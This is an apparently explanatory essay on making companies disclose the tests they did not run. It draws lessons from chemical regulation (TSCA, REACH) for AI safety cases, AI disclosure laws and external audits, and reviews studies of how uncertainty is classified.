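Under the original US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a lack of data about a chemical favoured its maker. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to justify any order to test a chemical already on sale. The EPA had to show that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that companies made a lot of it and exposure might be substantial. The agency could therefore need evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would provide such evidence.

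The EPA took between two and ten years to finish a testing rule. By 2009, it had issued rules for only about 200 of the roughly 80,000 chemicals in use.

Companies introduced about 700 new chemicals a year. They had to notify the agency and hand over any test data they already had, but they did not have to run new tests. About 85% of the notices contained no health or safety test data. Some tests took more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had little reason to run them. The Act required companies to report data suggesting a substantial risk, but a company that had run no tests had no such data to report.

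In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (1997) argued that American courts added to the problem. People who sue a manufacturer over an illness must produce research showing that the product caused it, but the manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research. Wagner called the result "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge". A company can usually avoid liability if it has no research, while voluntary testing may give its opponents evidence. Even an exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect it. In the calculation above, testing can therefore raise the company's expected loss from any hazard it fails to fix. Wagner reported that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. The courts' rules were only part of the cause, since markets and regulators had also failed to produce this research.

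Companies can also influence the research that does exist. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) describes how many companies have delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the science that courts rely on, especially in biomedicine.

Congress rewrote much of the Act in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first showing a risk, and it must decide on each new chemical before the maker can sell it. The law may change again. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, compares drafts that the House and Senate released in January and February 2026.

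### "No data, no market"

The European Union reversed the default with a regulation called REACH. Its fifth article, *No data, no market* (2006), bars companies from making or selling a substance in the EU until they have registered it, where registration is required. The requirement starts at one tonne a year, and companies must supply more data for larger quantities.

The best evidence on the quality of these filings comes from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. In *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) examined 2,053 registration files for substances sold in quantities of 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year, checking eight topics in each file, such as damage to fertility and harm to wildlife. In a first screening, they found that only 8% of entries on average had a plain gap, meaning no suitable study, no substitute data and no adequate reason for leaving the test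 out.

But companies had supplied the standard test in only 12% of the other entries. In 57%, they relied on a waiver or on substitute data, most often "read-across", which uses results from a chemical with a similar structure. Oertel and colleagues then checked a random sample of 500 files more closely. On average, 45% of entries met the requirements, 24% did not, and the team could not reach a decision on the other 31%. At least 46% of the files had a deficiency, since that share fell short on harm to wildlife alone.

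The team mostly checked whether waivers and substitutes met formal conditions, not whether the science was good, so some entries that passed may be weak. Some undecided entries may be adequate.

For substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, the institute (BfR) found that about a third of the information met the requirements and another third lacked important data. It could not reach a conclusion on the rest within the project. It also warned against treating every waiver as an evasion, since REACH requires companies to consider alternatives to new tests, partly to spare animals.

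The 85% of American notices without health or safety data can't be compared directly with the 8% of European entries with a plain gap. The American figure covers new chemicals, often made in small amounts, and counts whether a notice had any such data. The comparison still suggests that reversing the default gets companies to file something on nearly every topic. What they file depends on what the regulator will accept and how likely anyone is to check.

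REACH originally required the European Chemicals Agency to check only 5% of files in each tonnage band. In the example above, a company saves $13 million by running a weak test instead of a good one. If every check exposed the weak test and led to the full $150 million restriction, the agency would have to check more than about 9% of files to remove that advantage, so at 5% the weak test would still be cheaper. The European Commission later told the agency to check many more files.

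In June 2026, SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) reported that the agency still saw problems with the availability and quality of data and with late updates to companies' registrations. The same review found that the quality of the files had improved, according to EU Transition Pathways, a European Commission website for industry. Enforcement is weaker at the border, where inspectors found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026). The inspections were targeted, so the rate for all imports may be lower. The Commission had planned to revise the law to improve compliance, but said in April 2026 that it would not do so during its current term.

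Britain's separate version of REACH shows that postponement can weaken a strict default. Most of its registrations still contained little data at the end of 2025 because transitional rules had deferred the requirement to submit it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore concentrated on new substances. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025* records 13 completed checks, six of which led to draft decisions.

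### What AI rules require developers to disclose

At the end of 2026, the main AI disclosure rules cover the tests developers have run in much more detail than the tests they have not run.

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must justify the decision that the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model.

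The code requires every signatory to assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for others. A developer therefore cannot skip assessing one of the four because nobody raised it. But the code does not require developers to list tests that staff proposed and managers turned down. The public sees at most a summary of the report. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and it set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers for breaking them.

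California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its fullest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must summarise the risk assessments they carried out, the results, and how far outsiders took part. They must also send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company cannot claim to have run a test that it never ran. It can leave an untested subject out of its report, although the omission could in some cases make the rest of the report misleading.

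New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended version closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. It has the same gap as California's law because it also mainly covers the assessments a developer makes.

Both state laws resemble the original American chemicals law because their disclosure duties depend largely on what a company already knows. The European code is closer to REACH, with a fixed set of questions and a duty to explain the limits of the answers. None of the three automatically restricts a model when a particular question goes untested.

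### Listing the tests that nobody ran

A developer could go further in its own safety cases without waiting for a law. Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to document decisions that trade one risk against another, and the reasons for them. For untested questions, the company would keep an entry like the shop's for every test it considered but did not run, and name an approver in each entry.

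REACH suggests an improvement, which is to limit the acceptable reasons. A chemicals company cannot simply write that a test was a low priority. It has to use one of the permitted grounds, such as that the test is technically impossible or that exposure is limited, and meet the conditions attached. It can also propose a test for later. A list for AI might look like this:

| Reason for not testing | What the author must attach |
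|---|---|
| A test of a similar model answers the question | The result, and an argument that the models are alike in the relevant way |
| Nobody has a valid test | An account of what the team tried, and an outside expert's opinion |
| Users cannot reach the dangerous function | The control that stops them, and a test of that control |
| The company will run the test later | A date, a budget and the limits that apply until then |

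The shop's manager dropped the password test because attacks on software seemed more likely and because the test would delay the launch. Neither reason is in the table. The company could honestly record both, but the default would still apply.

The approver should not be the person whose launch depends on the answer. In the shop's case, the head of product made the decision, so someone responsible for safety should sign instead. A second signature makes it harder for one manager to drop a test unnoticed, although it doesn't make a bad reason for dropping the test any better.

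### Treating unexamined questions as unsafe

A safety case already puts the burden of proof on the developer. The default would apply that burden to each question separately, so the developer would have to assume in any claim that a danger is present until someone has looked for it.

An untested question must have consequences for the product as well as the document. The shop's entry honestly states that the claim does not cover help with deceiving people, but the same visitors could still use the model and the company would lose nothing. Under a stronger default, the model could answer only questions about orders and products until the company had run the test. The company would probably lose some sales, which would give it more reason to pay £15,000 for a two-week test.

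Restrictions may also deprive users of something useful because of a danger that does not exist, so it makes sense to restrict only the uses for which evidence is missing. For example, a company that has not tested its AI for deception can restrict messages to staff without closing its whole website.

Someone also has to be able to enforce the limit. A company's own board can impose it, but can also lift it when a competitor launches first. Outside parties have less reason to lift it, such as a regulator, a customer who writes it into a contract, or an insurer who excludes untested dangers from coverage.

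### Outside reviewers who choose the questions

A company that picks both the questions and the tests can satisfy a default with weak evidence, as the calculation showed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting outside auditors define the measures and criteria themselves instead of only confirming the company's choices. The auditors would see internal records, interview staff, and examine how the company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave.

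Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, which relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody can do this yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the most advanced developers soon reach the second level, where auditors have more access to private information and rely less on the company's word.

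Letting an independent reviewer choose even a few tests could help. In the earlier example, six of the 15 dropped tests would have revealed a serious problem. A reviewer who ran three of the 15 at random would have about an 82% chance of including at least one of those six. A company that expected this would have less to gain from dropping the tests most likely to go badly.

Random selection can only pick questions that are already on the list, so reviewers should add some of their own and ask staff in private which tests they proposed. Reviewers also need to be independent of the company that pays them. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, setting standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and finding other ways to pay auditors.

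### Protection for staff who report

People inside the company may be the only ones who know that a test is missing from the list. Ezell and Bucknall include protection for people who report risks among seven groups of policy options. Their other suggestions include moving risk assessments outside the company and requiring the company to run certain experiments.

California's law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or activities they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

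This protection may not cover an employee who knows only that a manager cancelled a test. Without the test's results, the employee may be unable to point to a specific danger, and cancelling a test is not in itself a violation. If a company had to list cancelled tests, leaving one out would be a breach that an employee could report without knowing what the test would have found. This would make the protection more useful, provided that the law covered reports of such breaches.

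### Would the list ever end?

Anyone can think of another test, so a list of every test a company did not run would be useless. A company could also use such a list to hide an important omission among hundreds of trivial ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, similarly warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that if the definition of an incident is too broad, the volume of reports will hide the ones that matter.

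REACH avoids an endless list by fixing the topics in advance and requiring more of them for larger quantities of a chemical. A safety case could combine a short list of required questions, such as ones about the four dangers in the European code, with any question that someone has raised and whose answer could change a claim. The shop would have to list the password test because a tester proposed it, but not the thousands of prompts that nobody typed.

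Some questions would also cost too much to answer. In the 1997 article, Wagner separates "preventable" uncertainties, which remain because nobody paid for reasonable research, from questions that science cannot currently answer. One example of the latter is whether a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would require exposing three million animals to the chemical and using three million more for comparison.

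If every question like this counted as a failure, no company could release anything. A workable default would apply the full restriction only to questions the company could reasonably answer. Someone would have to accept the remaining doubts openly, with monitoring and limits on the possible harm. Companies would be tempted to call awkward questions unanswerable, so the table requires an outside opinion.

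### Dangerous details

A list of untested questions could help an attacker, perhaps more than a list of test results would, because it shows where nobody has checked the defences. Sharing the full list only with trusted readers would reduce that danger. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving government bodies the fullest information, and giving other developers and independent experts what they need to understand the risks and safeguards. A developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest a shortened public report and a complete one for the board, executives and sometimes regulators.

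Companies have already accepted this principle in voluntary commitments. According to *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), companies may withhold details under these commitments if sharing them would increase risk or if they are too commercially sensitive, but should share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

Companies could use the exception as an excuse to publish nothing. California's law limits this by requiring a company that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the original for five years. A safety case could follow the same rule. A reader who saw "two untested questions about attacks on software" would learn little about how to attack, but would know that the evidence was incomplete.

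### Evidence for a lawsuit

The hardest objection to a duty to list untested questions is that companies already have legal reasons to keep such questions out of writing, and the duty would add another. Kolt and colleagues warn that even a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies share less when they fear legal liability or penalties. Both claims are consistent with Wagner's account of chemicals companies, but neither source measures the effect on AI developers.

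Keeping no list also carries some legal risk for a company. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. A court might similarly blame an AI developer for skipping a cheap and obvious test, even if skipping it is common in the industry. Kierans and colleagues also cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough records of good governance can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. But a person harmed by an AI system would still have to prove what caused the harm, and Wagner argues that missing research makes this difficult.

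Kolt and colleagues suggest combining penalties for false reports with a legal "safe harbour" that would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a list of untested questions, the protection would have to be narrow. A law could prevent claimants from using an honest entry as proof of negligence, but the company would still be responsible for any harm, and the court could still examine its test results. False, late or missing entries would get no protection. Telling staff to keep quiet would then be legally risky, because a single old message about a cancelled test could show that the list was incomplete.

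## Testing whether classification improves the record

Requiring a list of untested questions would give reviewers a fuller register but would not show whether sorting the entries by kind is worth the time. Nobody appears to have published a trial applying an environmental classification to an AI safety case. The nearest evidence comes from small studies of modified crops and fish vaccines, a year of trials at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and experiments on how people interpret words for probability.

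### What would count as an improvement

People could mean several things by a better record:

- The authors find more unknowns, or more important ones.
- Different people give the same unknown the same label.
- Readers understand better what the authors do not know.
- Someone makes a better decision.

A classification could succeed on one of these and fail on another. Two reviewers of the shop's safety case might agree on every label but both overlook the danger of a visitor tricking an employee. A team might find ten more doubts, all trivial. An executive might understand the register and still make the same decision as before, because none of the doubts was serious enough to change it.

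Norton and colleagues say people should judge a classification by how well it guides the analysis of a particular case. By that standard, labeling a doubt about testing "uncertainty" is useful only if the company then runs a different kind of test from the one it would have run anyway.

### Finding more unknowns

Walker and colleagues' uncertainty matrix, which sorts each uncertainty by location, level and nature, has been tested more than most of these schemes. For the thesis *Uncertainty in policy relevant sciences*, Krayer von Krauss (2006) tried it in interviews with seven experts on canola, a type of oilseed rape. The experts reviewed an assessment the US Department of Agriculture had completed, because Krayer von Krauss could not get access to people carrying out a new one. The department had concluded that a canola modified to resist the herbicide glufosinate would not harm farming,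 mainly because farmers could kill stray plants with other herbicides or machinery.

In each interview, the experts commented on a diagram of how the crop might cause harm, looked for hidden assumptions, scored the evidence with pedigree criteria, and discussed possible surprises. They rated the level and nature of each uncertainty last.

They raised three concerns that the department had left out. Seed on sale was sometimes contaminated with genes for resistance to a second herbicide, which would make stray plants harder to kill. Many farmers clear their fields with glyphosate before sowing, and would have to pay for another herbicide if glyphosate-resistant canola became common. Exports of canola and mustard might also fall, because some countries restrict modified crops.

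The experts also identified two gaps in knowledge. Nobody knew much about what happens to the modified genes in soil, or about whether crosses between canola and its wild relatives would persist. The department had expected these crosses to die out because they were less fertile. One expert cited newer data showing that fertility fell to 50–60% in the first generation but recovered to 90% in later ones.

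The matrix is only partly responsible for this. The experts raised all five points in response to the diagram and the open questions, before they rated any level or nature, although the diagram did draw on the matrix's idea of location. They also had hindsight, since they discussed surprises in 2003, five years after the American approval. The department had limited its question to farming practices, so it had never tried to assess exports. No other group reviewed the same assessment with a plain list of doubts, so nobody can tell how many of these points the experts would have raised without the matrix.

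In 2005, Krayer von Krauss interviewed five academic scientists about transgene silencing, in which a gene that engineers have inserted into a plant stops working. Two biologists at a campaigning research group added another concern, although they did not consider themselves expert enough on the subject to join the panel. Engineers sometimes silence a virus gene on purpose to protect the plant from that virus, and if the silencing failed, the plant would produce much more viral protein than the plants that had passed the safety tests. Two of the experts found this plausible but doubted that the protein would be harmful, since ordinary fruit and vegetables probably contain plenty of viruses. This is only one example, but it suggests that inviting people with different concerns may reveal more than giving the same people a better form.

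*Mapping Uncertainties in Policy–Relevant Science* (Gillund, 2010) describes a similar study of DNA vaccines for farmed fish. Vets would inject fish with a ring of DNA that prompts an immune response. Twelve Norwegian scientists considered where the DNA might go in the fish and in the environment, and judged every step uncertain. They attributed most of the uncertainty to gaps that more research could close, although a few thought some uncertainties about release into the environment came from the complexity of nature.

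This was disappointing for a matrix designed to reveal deeper kinds of unknown. Gillund suggests that the scientists had little experience with the vaccines and found the terms unfamiliar, and that scientists usually expect research to reduce uncertainty. None of the seven canola experts mentioned that there might be harms nobody had yet suspected, either. Many of the fish scientists said the interviews had given them new insights, but a good conversation without the matrix might have done the same.

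People may not look for unknowns even when they have a classification for them. In 2016, 13 years after Walker and colleagues published the matrix, Skinner and colleagues wrote in *Where do uncertainties reside within environmental risk assessments* that many assessments still failed to identify uncertainties, although the studies they cited for this were from 2007 and 2008.

### Agreeing on the label

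The canola experts agreed much less on the labels than on the diagram. Krayer von Krauss asked them whether each uncertainty came mainly from natural variability or from a lack of knowledge. The table shows how many experts chose each answer. Some skipped subjects outside their field.

| Subject | Variability | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Which processes to include | 3 | 3 |
| Which parameters to include | 5 | 1 |
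| How farmers manage weeds and crops | 6 | 1 |
| Whether canola can breed with wild relatives | 2 | 5 |
| How seeds form, lie dormant and sprout | 4 | 2 |
| How well the resistant plants thrive | 2 | 5 |
| How well other weed control works | 3 | 2 |

The share of expert pairs who chose the same category gives a rough measure of agreement from these counts. On farmers' practices, for example, seven experts make 21 pairs, and the six who chose variability make 15 pairs that agree. Across all seven subjects, 64 of 118 pairs agree, or 54%. The same calculation for the gene-silencing study gives 62 of 126 pairs, or 49%, compared with about 50% if the experts had chosen by coin toss.

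Both groups were small, and the experts had to choose one answer even when they thought both causes mattered. Still, if specialists cannot agree on which of two labels applies, an author should not expect much agreement on five. The ordered questions in the procedure for AI safety cases might help because each is more specific, but that is also untested.

The experts differed just as much on levels of uncertainty. In the canola study, they rated each uncertainty from 0 (perfect knowledge) to 1 (total ignorance). For the gene-silencing study, Krayer von Krauss replaced this with a scale from 0 to 5, with a written description of each score. The scores for one type of small RNA molecule still ranged from 0 (scientists know its value exactly) to 4 (they can imagine some values but not the limits). One scientist gave a 3 or a 4 to eight of nine items, while the other four mostly gave lower scores.

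Krayer von Krauss also checked whether the experts' ratings matched their own priorities. Experts received 100 poker chips to spend on removing uncertainties. Someone who applied the ratings consistently would spend most on uncertainties that were large, strongly affected the conclusion and could be reduced by research. The experts did spend more on those they thought research could reduce, but otherwise their spending was largely unrelated to their ratings. They may have misunderstood the scales or favoured their own fields. The written descriptions improved consistency slightly at best.

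Training might help. Krayer von Krauss and Janssen (2005), in *Using the W&H integrated uncertainty analysis framework with non-initiated experts*, acknowledge that many of the concepts were unfamiliar to practising experts and perhaps controversial. Krayer von Krauss expected better results from people trained to use the matrix in their daily work, as the Dutch environmental agency was then training its staff to do. Gillund suggests explaining each term with examples from related technologies, but warns that examples can steer people towards particular answers.

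Training won't remove all disagreement, because some of it reflects different views of the world. Gillund also reports a study in which 62 Scandinavian scientists ranked statements about releasing modified crops. Thirty-two of them thought the environmental effects are unpredictable, and 25 thought the crops are useful and pose no unique risks. Everyone employed in the industry held the second view, and no ecologist did. The label a doubt gets could therefore depend on whom a company hires to write its register.

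Krayer von Krauss began the research expecting good definitions to lead people to a single correct description of each uncertainty, and later called this expectation naive. The thesis defends the vague terms because they make people discuss what the terms mean. That is reasonable in a meeting, but an executive who reads a register six months later can't ask the people who wrote it what they meant by "ignorance". Each row therefore needs a sentence explaining its label, which also lets a reader disagree with it.

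### What readers understand

The best evidence on readers concerns the climate panel's words for probability. In experiments published from 2009 onwards, David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. People tended to give figures closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they took "very likely" to mean a probability below the panel's 90% minimum. A later study found the same tendency across 24 countries. People came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word.

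A register has a similar problem, since its labels are ordinary words with special definitions. Many readers will take "uncertainty" to cover every row, and some will read "ambiguity" in the economists' sense. Budescu's results suggest printing a short definition in the row itself instead of in an appendix. For example, the shop could write "ambiguity: reviewers disagree about what counts as useful help". But nobody knows whether definitions would help as much here, because the labels, unlike probability words, have no numerical range that experimenters can check answers against.

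Professional readers may not know the vocabulary either. Boholm (2019), in *Risk Communication as Government Agency Organizational Practice*, interviewed 23 officials whose managers had chosen them as people who worked on communicating risk. They came from six Swedish agencies responsible for areas such as food, chemicals and transport. Only two offered a definition of risk, and the group agreed little on whether or how to tell the public about uncertainty. A company that sends a classified register to a regulator should not assume the reader knows the difference between uncertainty and indeterminacy.

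### Changing decisions

EFSA ran the largest trial of any of these tools. For a year from April 2016, ten of its scientific panels tried out its draft guidance on uncertainty in 13 case studies. Staff also held four training sessions that year, according to EFSA (2018). At the end, the ten working groups answered a survey, and 72 people, including scientists who assess risks and officials who act on their advice, attended a workshop.

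EFSA concluded that the uncertainty analysis took extra time and resources but made its assessments more transparent and scientifically valuable. In EFSA's *New uncertainty approach to make advice 'more transparent and robust'*, the head of its risk assessment department says that plant health panels were already analysing uncertainty explicitly, and that officials told them this helped with decisions. EFSA planned to introduce the guidance in general areas first and extend it later to regulated products such as pesticides and food additives.

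Officials' opinions are useful evidence, since they have to act on the advice. But no panel did the same assessment with and without the guidance, so the trial can't show that any decision improved. The organisation that wrote the guidance also ran the trial and reported the results. EFSA's method also combines uncertainties into an overall probability where possible, instead of sorting them into Stirling's or Wynne's kinds. The trial supports spending time assessing uncertainty, but it is weak evidence for any particular set of labels.

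People can also acknowledge a great deal of uncertainty without becoming more cautious or changing what they recommend. After the fish scientists had judged every step uncertain, half of them still saw no need to assess DNA vaccines more thoroughly than conventional ones. They may have been right about the vaccines, but Gillund disagreed, arguing that the failure to examine conventional vaccines closely did not justify repeating it with DNA vaccines.

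Krayer von Krauss did not test the effect on decisions. He suggested that researchers could do so by giving people information about uncertainty and asking them to make a simulated decision, or by following a real decision.

### A cheap test from safety engineering

Safety engineers have not produced much better evidence for their own methods. Graydon and Holloway's 2017 study tested confidence methods by making small changes to the inventors' own examples. It is useful mainly as a model of a test that is easy to run, because it did not require recruiting any teams.

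A researcher could test the labels in the same way by rewording each doubt without changing its meaning. "We do not know how visitors will phrase their requests" and "Visitors may phrase their requests in ways we have not tested" express almost the same doubt about the shop's model. If reviewers tend to call the first uncertainty and the second ignorance, the labels depend on the wording. A few dozen such pairs would be enough to reveal a serious problem before anyone pays for a full trial.

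### A trial that could settle the matter

A full trial would have teams review the same set of safety cases with different methods. The organisers would plant gaps in the cases, for example by leaving a key term undefined, removing a danger from the list, or mentioning a cancelled test only in a log at the back. Half of the teams would keep a plain list of defeaters, and the other half would use the classification. All teams would get the same amount of training and review time.

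The choice of gaps could decide the result. If the organisers planted four gaps for each of the five labels, the classification teams would know from their labels what to look for. It would be fairer to copy gaps that reviewers have found in real cases, and to have someone who has never seen the labels choose them. A third group of teams could receive open questions without labels, such as "Which words might two readers understand differently?", since the canola study suggests that questions may account for most of the benefit.

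The organisers also need to count false alarms. A team that writes down 300 doubts may catch every planted gap, but its list would be little use to an executive. Scorers should see every entry in the same format, with the labels removed, so that they cannot favour one method.

#### How many teams

Suppose each team looks for 20 planted gaps, and most teams find within about three gaps of their group's average (a standard deviation of three). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of four gaps between the averages of two groups, the organisers would need about ten teams in each group. For a difference of two gaps, they would need nearly 40 in each. If each team had three people working for three days, the smaller trial would take 180 person-days, roughly twice the effort of the April review of Google DeepMind's case.

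The organisers could reduce the number of teams needed by first having every team review one case with a plain list. They could then train half of the teams in the classification and give all of them a second case. Some teams are better at finding gaps, and the first scores would show which. If scores on the two cases had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score would roughly halve the number of teams needed. Having teams switch methods halfway through would work less well, because people who have learned the classification can't forget it.

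#### Gaps that nobody planted

Real cases also contain gaps that the organisers do not know about, and the overlap between teams gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose one team finds 12 unplanted gaps and another finds ten, with six found by both. The second team has found half of the first team's gaps. If it has also found half of all the unplanted gaps, there are about 20, of which the two teams have found 16 and missed about four.

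This assumes that every gap is equally easy to find. If some are so obscure that both teams miss them, the true number is higher. No trial can fully measure how well a method deals with ignorance, because the organisers must know about a gap in order to plant it. They could partly reduce this problem by using old safety cases for systems that later failed in unexpected ways, with identifying details removed.

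#### Measuring agreement

To measure agreement, two reviewers would label the same 40 doubts without consulting each other. Suppose 26 of their labels match, or 65%. Some of these matches would occur by luck, especially if both reviewers use one label often. If each of them labels 16 doubts uncertainty, 12 indeterminacy, eight ambiguity and four ignorance, the agreement expected by chance is:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

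A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance:

(0.65 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.5

The reviewers' agreement is therefore halfway between chance and perfect. With only 40 doubts, the estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 0.3 to 0.7, so the organisers would want to include more doubts or more pairs of reviewers. For rows with two labels, they could ask each reviewer to name the main one.

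Teams with a plain list have no labels to compare, so the organisers could instead ask everyone to choose the next step for each doubt from the same menu, such as running more of the same tests, running a different kind of test, defining a term, monitoring use or enforcing a condition. Comparing these choices is also closer to the standard that Norton and colleagues proposed. If the classification teams agreed on labels but agreed no more than the others on next steps, the labels would have added little.

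Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so an expert panel should decide in advance which responses would be adequate for each planted gap, and accept more than one response where the experts disagree.

#### Testing the effect on decisions

The finished registers could then go to people who approve products, each of whom would receive one from a randomly chosen group. Half of the cases would contain a gap serious enough to stop a launch, and the other half only minor ones. The organisers would count how many launches people wrongly approved and how many they wrongly refused. Both counts matter, because a register that led people to refuse every launch would stop all the dangerous products without helping anyone distinguish serious gaps from minor ones.

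### How classification can do harm

The most likely harm from classification is that people fill in the boxes instead of thinking. Gillund saw a similar problem when 18 people from the Norwegian salmon industry and related groups used Stirling's multicriteria mapping to compare types of fish feed. The software prompted participants for scores and weights, and some concentrated on these without explaining them well enough, although Gillund considered the explanations the most valuable part. Most participants enjoyed the exercise and thought the charts encouraged discussion, so the problem is not inevitable. An author can reduce it by writing the explanation before choosing a label.

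A classified register can also look more complete than it is. Thompson and Warmink (2017), in *Natural Hazard Modeling and Uncertainty Analysis*, recommend a version of the uncertainty matrix for natural hazards such as fires and floods, but warn that even experienced analysts may not identify every uncertainty. Like the original matrix, theirs has no column for total ignorance, and a reader who sees an entry in every column may forget that the matrix omits it.

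A 1978 experiment shows how easily people overlook what is missing from an organised list. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often various faults stop a car from starting, using a diagram with a branch for "all other problems". Some people saw a version with several major branches removed. They should have added the missing faults' share to "all other problems", but they added much less. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. A row for unknown dangers is therefore worth having, but readers will probably give it too little weight.

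A company can also use the label "ignorance" as an excuse. The shop's company might write, "Nobody can foresee every way visitors will misuse the model," and label the row "ignorance". The statement is true, but a tester has already foreseen the password trick and proposed a test for it. The label would make it look as if nobody could have answered a question that the company chose not to answer.

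Labelling an uncertainty irreducible carries the same danger. In the gene-silencing study, four of five scientists attributed the uncertainty about certain RNA molecules to natural variability, and Krayer von Krauss concluded that more research was unlikely to reduce it much. If the fifth scientist was right, this advice would direct money away from research that could have helped. As Gillund points out, scientists can't know in advance whether an uncertainty is reducible. The opposite mistake is to call every uncertainty a gap in knowledge, which can let a company keep promising more research while its product stays on sale.

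Before accepting the label "ignorance", a reviewer can ask who searched for unidentified dangers, what they examined, how long they spent and when they will search again.
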